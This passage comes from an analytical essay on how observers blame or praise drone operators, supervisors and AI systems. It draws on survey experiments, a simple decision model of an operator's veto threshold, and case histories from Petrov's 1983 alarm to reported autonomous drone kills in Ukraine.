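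It made hardly any difference whether the nurse was in the loop or on it, but taking her out of the loop changed the ratings of all three human parties. The change was very large for the nurse (more than 1.39 standard deviations) and smaller but still substantial for the IT staff and the board (more than 0.73). Participants presumably blamed the nurse much less when she had no part in the decision. The AI's rating stayed about the same throughout.

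People who treat the two positions alike may overlook how little time someone on the loop can have to intervene. Or they may have assumed the nurse had enough time in both versions, in which case it was reasonable to judge her the same way in both.

A second experiment, with 520 people, also varied how well people controlled the system. A well-controlled system reliably responded to the considerations that the people in charge would find decisive, and its behaviour could be traced to at least one person who understood its abilities and limits. When the system did not meet these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible. The abstract calls this effect pronounced, although it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. Ratings of the nurse, who had to work with the system, did not change significantly.

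A hospital differs from a war in ways that could affect how people assign blame. A nurse and her patient are on the same side, and nobody has ordered her to let him die. The chain of command, which may have influenced judgments of the drone pilot, is also weaker in a hospital. The experiments are still useful for military cases because participants could blame four possible targets, including a human supervisor.

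### Dutch defence staff and civilians

People who work for a military may judge drones differently from the public. *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) surveyed 239 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Defence (149 of them military personnel) and 294 civilians on an online work platform. It used a story similar to the vehicle example, in which a drone is protecting a supply convoy near Mosul in Iraq. A vehicle approaches at high speed, carrying four people with large weapon-shaped objects, and the driver is a known insurgent. The drone attacks and kills all four, along with five children playing near the road.

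Some participants read that the drone was human-operated, others that it was autonomous, and a third group that it was autonomous and had weighed the pros and cons before attacking. They then rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with the statement "The drone is to blame for the action."

The defence staff gave the human-operated drone an average of 23, compared with 15 and 18 for the two autonomous versions. The civilians did the opposite, giving the human-operated drone 29 and the autonomous versions 49 and 50. These averages are not enough to conclude that soldiers blame operators and civilians blame machines.

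The statement doesn't mention an operator, though. A civilian who thought the operator was entirely to blame for the children's deaths could have given "the drone" a zero. Someone in the defence ministry who thought the same might have taken "the drone" to include its crew and given it a higher number. The two groups may therefore have agreed about the operator and only read the statement differently. They also differed in other ways. Nearly all the defence staff were men, and they received the survey through colleagues. Verdiesen and colleagues warn against comparing the two samples directly. The survey cannot show how either group would blame an operator, which one more question would have measured.

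### Why the results conflict

These studies differ on whether people blame humans more than machines. Meier and colleagues found no difference. Kneer and Christen's participants held a human pilot much more responsible than an AI. *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* took real incidents in which an AI did something wrong and rewrote them with human culprits, and people judged the humans more blameworthy. In the strike dilemma, whether people blamed the human more depended on what the decision-maker did.

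Some of the disagreement probably comes from wording. In *Hazardous machinery*, people blamed the same kind of device more when the story called it an "autonomous robot" than when it called it a "machine". People may also answer differently when asked who is "responsible" than when asked who is "to blame". Kneer and Christen asked about causal and moral responsibility separately, but the car study acknowledges that its participants may have blamed the machine only in the sense that it caused the crash.

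People may also blame a machine as a way of blaming whoever is behind it. In the car study, participants blamed the car about as much as its manufacturer and programmer. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) asked people to justify their blame of AI systems, and those who mentioned the developer or the user also blamed the user slightly more, though this link accounted for only about 1% of the variation. If some people say "the AI" when they mean its makers, they may still be blaming humans when they give the machine a high blame rating.

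Excluding people who won't judge the machine can also change the result. Suppose that those who were willing to judge the autonomous drone in the strike dilemma gave it an average of 40 points of blame out of 100 (an invented figure). If the other 49% would have given it none, the average for everyone would be about 20. It isn't obvious which figure is better. The first describes people who accept the story's premise, and the second is closer to the reaction a military would face if it tried to explain a real strike to the public.

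The studies also gave people different targets to blame:

| Study | Whom or what participants could blame |
|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues | One decision-maker: the pilot, the AI or the drone |
| Kneer and Christen | The pilot (human or AI) and the general |
| Furlough and colleagues | The human, the robot and the surroundings |
| Verdiesen and colleagues | "The drone" |
| *In the loop, out of sync* | The AI, the nurse, the IT staff and the hospital board |

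Someone who is angry about a child's death and can rate only the drone may give it blame that she would otherwise have given to the commander. The response format also matters. Furlough and colleagues asked participants to divide the blame, so giving more to the robot left less for the human. With separate ratings, a participant can blame everyone completely. This difference in format alone might explain why more autonomy seemed to reduce the blame on the human in the workplace stories but not in *Hazardous machinery*.

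Studies with a human supervisor deserve the most weight on the question of operators, though few of them concern weapons. They suggest that people blame a supervisor considerably less only if she has no part in the decision. It is much less certain whether people also take account of a short deadline or a blurred image, because these studies mainly varied the machine and the supervisor's formal role.

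### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) applies the idea to military teams of humans and AI systems. After civilians die, the public may see the operator as negligent or even malicious and ignore the wider causes of the deaths. The operator may have fully understood the situation and still felt like a cog in a machine. On this account, taking the blame for what the whole system did can itself cause moral injury.

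The idea combines the claim that people blame operators for things the operators could not control with the claim that this blame shields someone or something else. The experiments give some support to the first claim and rather little to the second.

The nurse is the best evidence for the first claim. When the hospital's system was poorly controlled, her job became harder through no fault of her own, yet participants held her just as responsible. The car study also fits the claim, because people judged a human who failed to correct a mistake more harshly than a machine that did the same. But the nurse's rating changed so much when she was out of the loop that people plainly do care whether she had any part in the decision. They may judge control crudely, considering only whether she could have stepped in, not how realistic that was.

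The evidence seems to give less support to the second claim, that the operator shields everyone else from blame. Participants blamed the IT staff and the board more when the system was badly designed, even though they could have blamed the nurse. Kneer and Christen's participants shifted blame towards the general when a machine dropped the bomb, and Furlough's gave an autonomous robot nearly as much blame as the human.

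However, these experiments may not test the idea properly, because participants learn from the story that the system was faulty or that a board had commissioned it. After a real strike, the public may know only that a drone crew killed a family, and the organisation that could tell them about the faulty software has reasons not to. Part of Danaher's worry about misplaced blame is that manufacturers and owners may deliberately steer it. If people blame the IT staff when they hear about them, an organisation can protect its developers and commanders by not mentioning them. Operators could then become crumple zones even if people judge fairly on the facts they have.

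A better test would use the vehicle example and vary what the operator could do. In one version she has two minutes and a clear image, in another she has four seconds and a blurred image, and in a third her veto button is broken. The software makes the same mistake and the same family dies in all three. If people blamed her equally each time, that would be strong evidence for the first claim. Half the participants could also be told about the commander who set the deadline and the company that wrote the software, to test whether people blame the operator less when they know about the others involved.

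### Praise for a correct veto

Nearly all this research concerns blame. Furlough and colleagues wrote only about failures, Kneer and Christen wrote about a war crime, and the hospital experiments were about a preventable death. None of these studies reports how much praise observers would give an operator whose veto saved civilians. The strike dilemma includes a decision to spare a child, but the reported comparison concerns how much people blamed the pilot for that decision.

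*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) reviews experiments in which people worked with a robot and then divided responsibility for the result. Participants tended to credit themselves for successes and, when the robot was their supervisor, to blame it for failures. But they were judging their own work, so the results are better evidence of self-flattery than of how an observer would treat an operator.

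*Who is responsible?* (2025) describes a general bias in which people hold a larger group responsible for good events than for bad ones. If onlookers judge drone crews this way, an operator who correctly vetoes a strike would share the credit with the analyst who sharpened the image, the commander who listened and perhaps the software that flagged the target as doubtful. If she had approved the strike, she might have taken most of the blame. Nobody seems to have tested this with military operators.

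This would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could describe all four outcomes of the vehicle example and ask participants how much praise and blame the operator, the software and the commander deserve in each case. The correct veto would need some care, because participants have to learn that the vehicle carried civilians, and real observers often never do. One group could read that a checkpoint later stopped the vehicle and found a family inside, while another group reads only that it drove on. The second group might well praise the operator less, or blame her for letting a possible enemy escape, although she made the same decision for the same reasons.

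## How praise and blame change operators' decisions

An operator who knows how others will judge her may consider this when she decides whether to strike the vehicle. If her commander reprimands her for every missed target and nobody thanks her for sparing a family, she has a reason to approve strikes she has doubts about. The strength of that reason depends on how likely she thinks the vehicle is to be carrying civilians, and on the reaction she expects after each of the four outcomes.

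### A model of the operator's choice

A simple model, with all values invented for illustration, can combine these expectations. Suppose that the operator cares only about praise and blame, and let $p$ be the chance that the vehicle carries civilians. She gets praise $R_a$ for a correct approval and $R_v$ for a correct veto, and blame $B_a$ for a wrong approval and $B_v$ for a wrong veto.

| | The vehicle is a lawful target | The vehicle carries civilians |
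|---|---|---|
| **The operator approves** | Praise, $R_a = 2$ | Blame, $B_a = 10$ |
| **The operator vetoes** | Blame, $B_v = 4$ | Praise, $R_v = 6$ |

If she approves, she has a chance of $1-p$ of earning praise and a chance of $p$ of incurring blame, so on average she can expect $(1-p)R_a - pB_a$. If she vetoes, she can expect $pR_v - (1-p)B_v$. The veto is better for her when

$$p(R_v + B_a) > (1-p)(R_a + B_v),$$

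which is the same as

$$p > \frac{R_a + B_v}{R_a + B_v + R_v + B_a}.$$

With the values in the table, the threshold is 6/22, so she vetoes the strike if she thinks the chance of civilians is higher than about 27%.

Now suppose nobody notices correct vetoes, so $R_v$ is 0. The threshold rises to 6/16, or 0.375. If people also excuse her for following the software, so $B_a$ falls from 10 to 4, the threshold rises to 6/10. She would then approve a strike even if she thought the vehicle was slightly more likely than not to be carrying a family.

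Most operators presumably don't want to kill a family, however others would judge them. If the operator in this example also assigns a moral penalty of 10 to wrongful approval, her threshold falls to 6/20, or 0.30, so her conscience offsets nearly all of the distortion.

How much risk to civilians an operator should accept depends on what the strike would achieve, so none of these thresholds is the correct one. Stopping a truck full of rockets heading for a village could justify more risk than stopping a truck with one rifleman in it. The model shows only whether praise and blame push the operator to accept more risk or less.

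Doubling all four values would not change the threshold, because only their proportions matter. Praise and blame are also interchangeable in the formula, so six points of praise for correct vetoes have the same effect as six extra points of blame for wrongful approvals. A commander who wants more caution could use either, but he can praise correct vetoes only if he finds out which ones were correct. If he can't tell and blames every veto equally, $R_v$ becomes -4 and the threshold rises from 0.27 to 0.50. Operators might reasonably expect such treatment from people like the participants in Malle and colleagues' study, who blamed a pilot more for cancelling a strike than for launching it.

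The formula treats $p$ as fixed, but an operator can often learn more by looking again. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that civilians are in the vehicle and would approve the strike without checking further. A careful check would settle the matter. It helps her only if civilians are there, because she then gets 6 points of praise instead of 10 of blame, a gain of 16. The check is therefore worth 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 points to her on average. If nobody notices correct vetoes and the software shields her from some of the blame, the gain falls to 4 and the check is worth only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points. If she counts the effort of checking as 1 point, she would check in the first situation but not in the second. Doubling all the values would matter here because it would double the benefit of checking without making the check any harder.

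### Leniency towards people who rely on machines

The large rise to 0.60 depends on the assumption that people blame an operator much less if she followed a machine. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested a similar idea with money. They had 149 people at a German university solve ten logic puzzles. Each person then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was someone else in the room for 76 people and, for the other 73, an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people did.

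One randomly chosen answer decided whether the other participant got a bonus. That participant could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4, and set an amount in advance for each combination of choice and outcome. After a failure, people who had delegated to the algorithm received an average of 12.96 units, compared with 8.53 for people in the same group who had used their own answers (p = .041). Delegating to a person made little difference after a failure (8.26 against 7.29). After a success, delegating made no significant difference in either group.

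The averages are all positive, so participants typically responded to failure by reducing the reward, not by punishing. Using the algorithm was worth about 44 cents. The experiment is also weaker evidence of a difference between machines and people than it seems, because Feier and colleagues tested the effect in each group separately. A rough calculation from their p-values suggests that the difference between the two effects has a p-value of about 0.2, far from significant. The advantage of 4.43 units is less than 6% of the full range from -40 to 40. If operators receive equally little leniency, cutting $B_a$ from 10 to 4 is far too large a change. A cut to 9 would raise the threshold only from 0.375 to 0.40.

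The operator also has to expect the leniency for it to influence her. Feier's participants apparently didn't. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, not a significant difference, and people delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. Feier and colleagues warn that people may start to exploit the leniency once they know about it. An operator who has watched several colleagues escape blame by citing the software may already know.

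Other experiments found that people sometimes use machines to behave worse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported past die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites research in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a human, although its title reports a beneficial effect in a game about a shared risk. Like the results of the earlier experiment on sharing money, these findings may not apply to military strikes.

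In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail judges, whose mistakes have real consequences. The judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results fit the explanation that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability for a mistake. An earlier version of the paper (Albright, 2024) describes the recommendation as "reputational cover" for visible mistakes, such as releasing someone the police later arrest for a violent crime.

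A judge who releases a defendant takes a visible risk, as an operator does when she approves a strike. If the explanation is right, a recommendation to strike could lower $B_a$ in the same way. But some judges may have followed the recommendations because they found them convincing, and leniency helps the defendant, whereas a strike can kill the people in the vehicle.

A recommendation can also increase the penalty for wrongly disagreeing with it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences (2022)* presents a mathematical model in which a person suffers an additional loss if they choose the safe action against a machine's advice and the risky action would have been right. For the operator, the additional loss would be extra blame for vetoing a strike that the software had correctly recommended. If this raised $B_v$ from 4 to 8 and the other values stayed as in the table,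 the threshold would rise from 0.27 to 0.38, so she would need to be more confident that there were civilians in the vehicle before she vetoed the strike.

### Defensive decisions

A defensive decision is one that people make because it is easy to justify later, even if they think another option is better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, looked for such decisions among bail judges facing competitive elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, but they returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. The rate of pretrial misconduct changed little, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

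Detention is the defensive choice for a judge because voters can hear about a crime by someone she released, but are unlikely to hear that someone she detained would have behaved well. An operator's defensive choice depends on whose criticism she fears, and it can change even when her view of what is in the vehicle does not. Suppose newspapers are covering civilian deaths closely, and $B_a$ rises from 10 to 30. The threshold falls from 0.27 to 0.14, so she vetoes many strikes that she would previously have approved. If instead her commander is furious about a truck that got away, and $B_v$ rises from 4 to 30, the threshold rises to 0.67, and she approves strikes that she would previously have vetoed.

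An operator's concern for her reputation might also make her reject good advice from software. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion (2024)* argues that fully rational people may override an algorithm, even when this is inefficient, because they care about how others see their abilities. An operator who agrees with the software 500 times in a row may worry that her commander will wonder why he needs her. The paper suggests that the problem would shrink if only the decision-maker saw the algorithm's advice, but employers who promise not to look at it may later be tempted to. A military would have another reason to record the advice, since investigators would want to see it after a strike killed civilians.

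None of these studies measured how the prospect of praise or blame affects military operators' decisions to strike. Salatino and colleagues had cadets make decisions about simulated attacks, but did not vary the praise or blame the cadets could expect. The sizes of all four values for a real drone crew, and how much crews respond to them, are therefore still guesses. The research on judges suggests that a military could find out by comparing how often its operators veto strikes before and after a heavily publicised strike on civilians. It would have to allow for changes in the targets, because an enemy may also behave differently after such a strike.

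### Does accountability make operators check?

According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance (2024)*, Vasconcelos and colleagues treat excessive reliance on AI as the result of weighing the time and effort of checking it against the consequences of a mistake. If checking is the greater burden, a rational person doesn't check. Their five studies supported this idea. People used the AI's explanations more often when good performance earned them a larger reward, and easier explanations reduced their overreliance. This fits the calculation about the operator's check, but a bonus for good performance is not the same as the threat of a reprimand.

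The evidence on accountability itself is less clear. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes simulated flight tasks that students and commercial pilots did with automated aids. In both groups, people who considered themselves accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. However, *Automation Bias*, also by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports an experiment in which holding professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who felt accountable did check more, but the researchers found this link in an analysis they did after the experiment. Feeling accountable may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

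Telling people that they are responsible may do very little to make them check an AI system's advice. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Some received only general information about the system, others also learned that it could make errors, and a third group learned that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors increased checking, and people who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. The reminder of responsibility did not increase checking. This surprised Kupfer and colleagues, who cite an earlier flight simulation in which making people responsible for their performance or accuracy had reduced automation bias.

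The difference between the two messages makes sense, because an operator who hears that the software may confuse minibuses with trucks has a reason to check the label. If she hears only that she is responsible, she learns nothing about the software, and she may have known that she was responsible already. In the model, a reminder of responsibility changes the praise and blame she expects only if she thinks someone will act on it. If a commander tells operators that they are accountable but never reviews their decisions, they have little reason to decide differently.

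### Medals for drone crews

A medal is the most visible praise a military can give. In February 2013, US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal, for extraordinary achievements with a direct impact on military operations. It was meant largely for drone crews and cyberwarfare specialists, and did not require valour in combat. It would have ranked above the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart, which goes to troops wounded or killed by an enemy.

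Veterans' groups objected mainly to the medal's rank. The Association of the United States Navy supported the medal but thought it ranked too high, and the Veterans of Foreign Wars argued that medals for direct combat must mean more than medals for service in the rear. Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, ordered a review in March and cancelled the medal in April, before anyone had received it.

Its replacement is a small bronze letter "R", for "remote", which recipients wear on certain existing awards. The Pentagon announced it in January 2016, and the Navy first awarded it in 2017, to two drone operators from a Marine squadron. In 2019 the US Air Force created the Remote Combat Effects Campaign Medal for people who directly take part in combat operations from a distance.

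The criteria for the "R" seem to favour strikes over restraint. They cover the "hands-on employment of a weapon system" and other war-fighting activities with a "direct and immediate impact" on an operation. Firing a missile at a lawful target clearly qualifies. A veto might count as one of the other activities, but only if somebody can show there were civilians inside. The cancelled medal also favoured strikes. Its design included a star that symbolised an explosion and the "neutralization" of a target, and Panetta defended it by praising remote operators who "remove the enemy from the field of battle".

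The Air Force's campaign medal is more neutral because a crew that vetoes a strike can take part in an operation as directly as one that fires. For the same reason, the medal gives no special credit for a difficult veto.

The wording of awards is only indirect evidence of what commanders reward. A commander could nominate a crew for spotting children on a road, and an award for destroying something may be given for protecting people. Task & Purpose's *Air Guard pilots downed over a dozen Iranian drones* (2026) reports that three F-16 pilots received the Distinguished Flying Cross for shooting down at least 15 drones and missiles during Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. These pilots were in the air, so they are not an example of remote crews being recognized, but their awards show how a number can help document a success. An operator who has correctly vetoed 15 strikes may have nothing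 comparable to put in a citation.

Militaries also praise soldiers in less formal ways. In February 2026, the US Army's chief of staff gave coins to soldiers who had competed in contests called Best Drone Operator, Hunter/Killer and Best Innovation Team, according to a photo caption in *1st Cavalry Division Best Drone Warfighter competitors receive coins* (Lessard-Terry, 2026). The contests may have tested whether soldiers could recognise a target they should refuse to attack, but none of the contest names suggests this.

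To find out whether awards favour strikes, researchers would need to compare the share of successful strikes mentioned in citations with the share of refusals mentioned. If an operator expected a medal to add 4 points to $R_a$, her threshold would rise from 0.27 to 0.38. But medals are rare, so the hope of one probably influences operators much less than a commander's daily comments do. Recognition for restraint also tends to require unusually clear proof, as with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged a missile warning to be false in 1983.

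### Deterrence and concealment

The case for blaming operators is that some are careless and would take more care if carelessness had consequences. A higher $B_a$ lowers the threshold for a veto and makes checking more worthwhile. The consequences may need to go beyond disapproval. Feier and colleagues, citing work by Klepper and Nagin, say that punishment deters wrongdoers much more than merely being blamed.

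Deterrence works best when operators can avoid punishment by doing their jobs properly. If a military punishes operators for skipping checks, they can respond by doing the checks. But if it punishes them for every civilian death, including those no check could have prevented, they can protect themselves only by vetoing more strikes. Some commanders may want more vetoes, but this would be a crude way to get them, because operators would also refuse strikes that could save lives.

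The argument that blame encourages concealment concerns what an operator does after a strike. Suppose she realises that she has killed civilians and that nobody else has noticed. If she reports it, she gets 10 points of blame. If she keeps quiet, there is a 30% chance that someone finds out, in which case she gets 10 points for the deaths and another 10 for hiding them. Her expected blame for keeping quiet is therefore 6 points, so an operator who cared only about minimising blame would not report the deaths.

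Now the military doubles the blame for the deaths to 20 points and leaves the extra blame for concealment at 10. The operator gets 20 points of blame if she reports what happened but only 9 on average if she keeps quiet, so she has an even stronger motive to hide it. The harsher rule also deters her less than it appears to. Before the strike, she can expect 9 points of blame for a wrongful approval that she later conceals, less than an honest operator would have expected under the milder rule. Meanwhile, the military doesn't learn that its software misidentified a minibus as a truck, and the next operator may make the same mistake.

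These numbers are invented too, and none of the experiments above measured whether blame leads operators to hide their mistakes. The argument is still serious, and non-punitive reporting systems in aviation rest on a version of it. Its strength depends heavily on how likely a mistake is to be discovered. If that chance were 70% in the original example, an operator would lose 14 points on average by keeping quiet and only 10 by reporting, so she would do better to report. The risk of concealment is therefore greater when a strike hits a remote village that no investigator will visit than when an independent team reviews every video. Her commander may make a similar calculation if the deaths could damage his career, and he may have more power to prevent a review.

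Operators can give inaccurate reports without being dishonest. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots were likely to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that had not been there. An operator who insists that she saw a rifle may sincerely believe it. A harsher punishment for lying would not correct her memory, but a recording might.

Praise for correct vetoes could encourage caution without giving operators a reason to hide mistakes. An operator who has killed civilians may hope that nobody watches the video, but one who has spared them has good reason to show it to her commander. The commander would still have to watch it himself, because an operator who hopes for praise may remember her doubts about the vehicle as more justified than they were.

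## Who was praised or blamed in real cases

Stanislav Petrov's decision to disbelieve a missile alarm is probably the best-known example of a military operator correctly overruling a machine, and his superiors never rewarded him for it. In the other cases below, people died, and investigators had to decide who, if anyone, was at fault. Few of these cases involve much artificial intelligence, but in all of them people relied on machines to find, watch or classify a target.

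### The Soviet missile alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable.

Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way, and they would have had only minutes to decide on a response. He could not launch anything himself. He reported the alarm as a malfunction because he thought a real attack would begin with hundreds of missiles and because he did not trust such a new system. In 2013 he told the BBC that he had never been certain the alarm was false and had put the odds at about even.

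Even at those odds, his report was easy to defend. Ground radar would have picked up any real missiles some minutes later, while a Soviet counterattack in response to a false alarm would have started a nuclear war.

No missiles arrived. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites' sensors registered as the flare of a launch. According to Petrov, General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, at first praised him and promised him a reward. Investigators then asked why he had not filled in his log during the alarm. He replied that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He got a reprimand for the log and no reward.

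Petrov believed that his superiors could not reward him without punishing the influential people responsible for the faulty system. This explanation is his own, and the Soviet military did not publish its inquiry. If he was right, the case is an example of an organisation protecting its technology at an operator's expense. Votintsev later confirmed that Petrov had acted correctly.

Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s. He later received several international awards, including the Dresden Peace Prize in 2013. Admirers began calling him the man who saved the world. That may be too generous, because nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

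### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system acted on false alarms during the invasion of Iraq, and three allied airmen died. The Patriot tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles, and can fire either automatically or after a person approves.

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado jet that was returning to base. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew thought it was heading toward them. They sent a signal that the Tornado's identification equipment should have answered automatically, but it didn't, probably because it had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, which made it hard to consult anyone who could see more of the airspace. The crew shot down the jet, killing Flight Lieutenants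 Kevin Main and David Williams.

The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. They could have held their fire, and the board thought the system would then probably have reclassified the jet. But the board also found that the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms.

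On April 2, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command concluded that the battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that an officer told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a shot. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer did not know that the order would cause a launch. Whether that excuses the officer depends on whether someone in that job should have known the battery's mode.

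The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot missile system's performance and reported in 2005 that it operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. That makes sense during a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 there were about 60 Patriot units and some 41,000 allied flights. The board reasoned that under those conditions even very rare errors could bring down friendly aircraft.

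There seems to be no public record of the US Army punishing either crew. Both official reports put much of the blame on design and training, which seems roughly fair in the case of the crew that shot down the Tornado. That crew had a minute to act and believed they were about to die, while the people who sent the battery to war without its communications equipment had more time to think. The one check available to the crew also appeared to confirm the threat.

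### The Uruzgan strike of 2010

Early on February 21, 2010, three vehicles carrying Afghan civilians were driving through Uruzgan province, in the same district as a US special forces team. A Predator drone followed them for more than three hours. It supplied video, and people chose the targets. The drone's crew, at an air base in Nevada, described the video by radio to the team's commander, who could not see it himself.

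The crew had no authority to order the strike, but they largely controlled what the commander knew. Analysts in Florida were watching the same video and reported seeing children. In a transcript that the journalist David Cloud obtained and published in 2011, members of the crew doubt this, and one complains that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. Later reports described the children as "adolescents". The commander came to believe that about 20 men of fighting age were preparing to attack his team, although the vehicles had turned away from it.

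He ordered an attack, and two helicopters fired on the vehicles. A US estimate put the number of dead at 15 or 16. Village elders counted 23, including two boys aged three and four.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US military's investigation, called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He also faulted command posts in Afghanistan, where staff did not properly analyse information suggesting that the passengers were civilians. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including a brigade commander and a battalion commander, and disciplined two junior officers.

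The findings criticized the Predator crew most harshly, but the known penalties went to officers in Afghanistan. One likely reason is that the crew belonged to the Air Force and did not answer to McChrystal, who could only ask Air Force commanders to open their own investigation. There seems to be no public record of what penalty, if any, the crew received.

McHale's criticism of the crew seems deserved. They had hours to watch, and other analysts had told them about the children. But the commander could have asked how sure the crew were, and the staff in the command posts could have told him what they knew.

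### The Kabul strike of 2021

On August 26, 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and many Afghans at Kabul airport. US forces expected a second attack, and intelligence reports led them to look for a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. On August 29, drones followed one for about eight hours.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The people watching him thought he had visited a militant hideout and loaded explosives into his car, but the containers he loaded were probably full of water. When he reached home, a drone fired a missile at the car, and the explosion killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

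The strike team had far more time than the officer who described spending 20 seconds on each target from Lavender, and it could have called off the strike until just before the end. But it could not question the man or search the car. Over eight hours of video, the team also had time to interpret innocent errands to fit what it already believed.

General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, initially called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on September 17, a week after the *New York Times* published a detailed reconstruction of Ahmadi's day. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike and in November called it an honest mistake, caused by errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the law of war. He also said that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before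 the launch, but only to someone looking for one.

If viewers had to look for a child to see one, an operator who was concentrating on a suspected bomb may have an excuse for missing a child in the corner of the screen. The people who organised the strike have less of an excuse if they assigned nobody to look for children.

In December the Pentagon announced that it would punish no one. Steven Kwon, the president of Ahmadi's aid organisation, called the decision shocking. However, the Biden administration built up the Pentagon's capacity to prevent civilian harm after the deaths in Kabul, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

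### The Ukrainian test near Bakhmut

On June 10, 2026, *New Scientist* revealed a test in which reportedly nobody could watch the target until the end, unlike in the strikes on Uruzgan and Kabul, where people did. A senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told the magazine that fully autonomous drones had been set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut.

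Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, said Ukrainian forces sent out ten quadcopters in a "Terminator mode" to search for and attack targets. According to him, nobody could stop the drones once they were on their way. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that "there is no connection to the drone at all" and that operators could not see its video. The test reportedly killed two Russian soldiers.

The evidence is thin and consists mostly of Kokhanovskyy's word. Small Wars Journal reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, so he has an interest in showing that such weapons work, although admitting to the test could also embarrass him. If the drones sent back no video, somebody must have learned of the deaths in another way, perhaps from a second drone or from soldiers nearby. Without evidence from such a source, we can only infer that the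 software chose those two men and that the quadcopters killed them.

No official finding, penalty or reward is publicly known. If the account is true, responsibility starts with the people who chose the area and launched the drones. They may have had good reason to think that only enemy soldiers, who are normally lawful targets, were there. But Kokhanovskyy said that the drones would kill everything they saw. That could include a wounded man, a civilian who had refused to leave, or soldiers trying to surrender, like those in Sparrow's example. The people who launched the drones accepted that risk, and they could not call off the attack if someone tried to surrender.

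### The Zaporizhzhia drone

The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 left more physical evidence. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer called a Jetson Orin in the wreckage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the computers recovered from this attack and from intact test drones had no encryption, so investigators could read the terrain images the drones used to navigate and the code that listed the kinds of object they would attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the aircraft had no antennas for remote control.

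That is good evidence that the drone could choose a target without a pilot. Ukrainian air defence officials also say that it flew in a group of about half a dozen aircraft, none of which emitted radio signals, though this is harder for outsiders to check. The investigators reasonably inferred that the software itself picked the propane tanks at the petrol station, but the code shows what the software had learned to recognise, not necessarily what it recognised that day.

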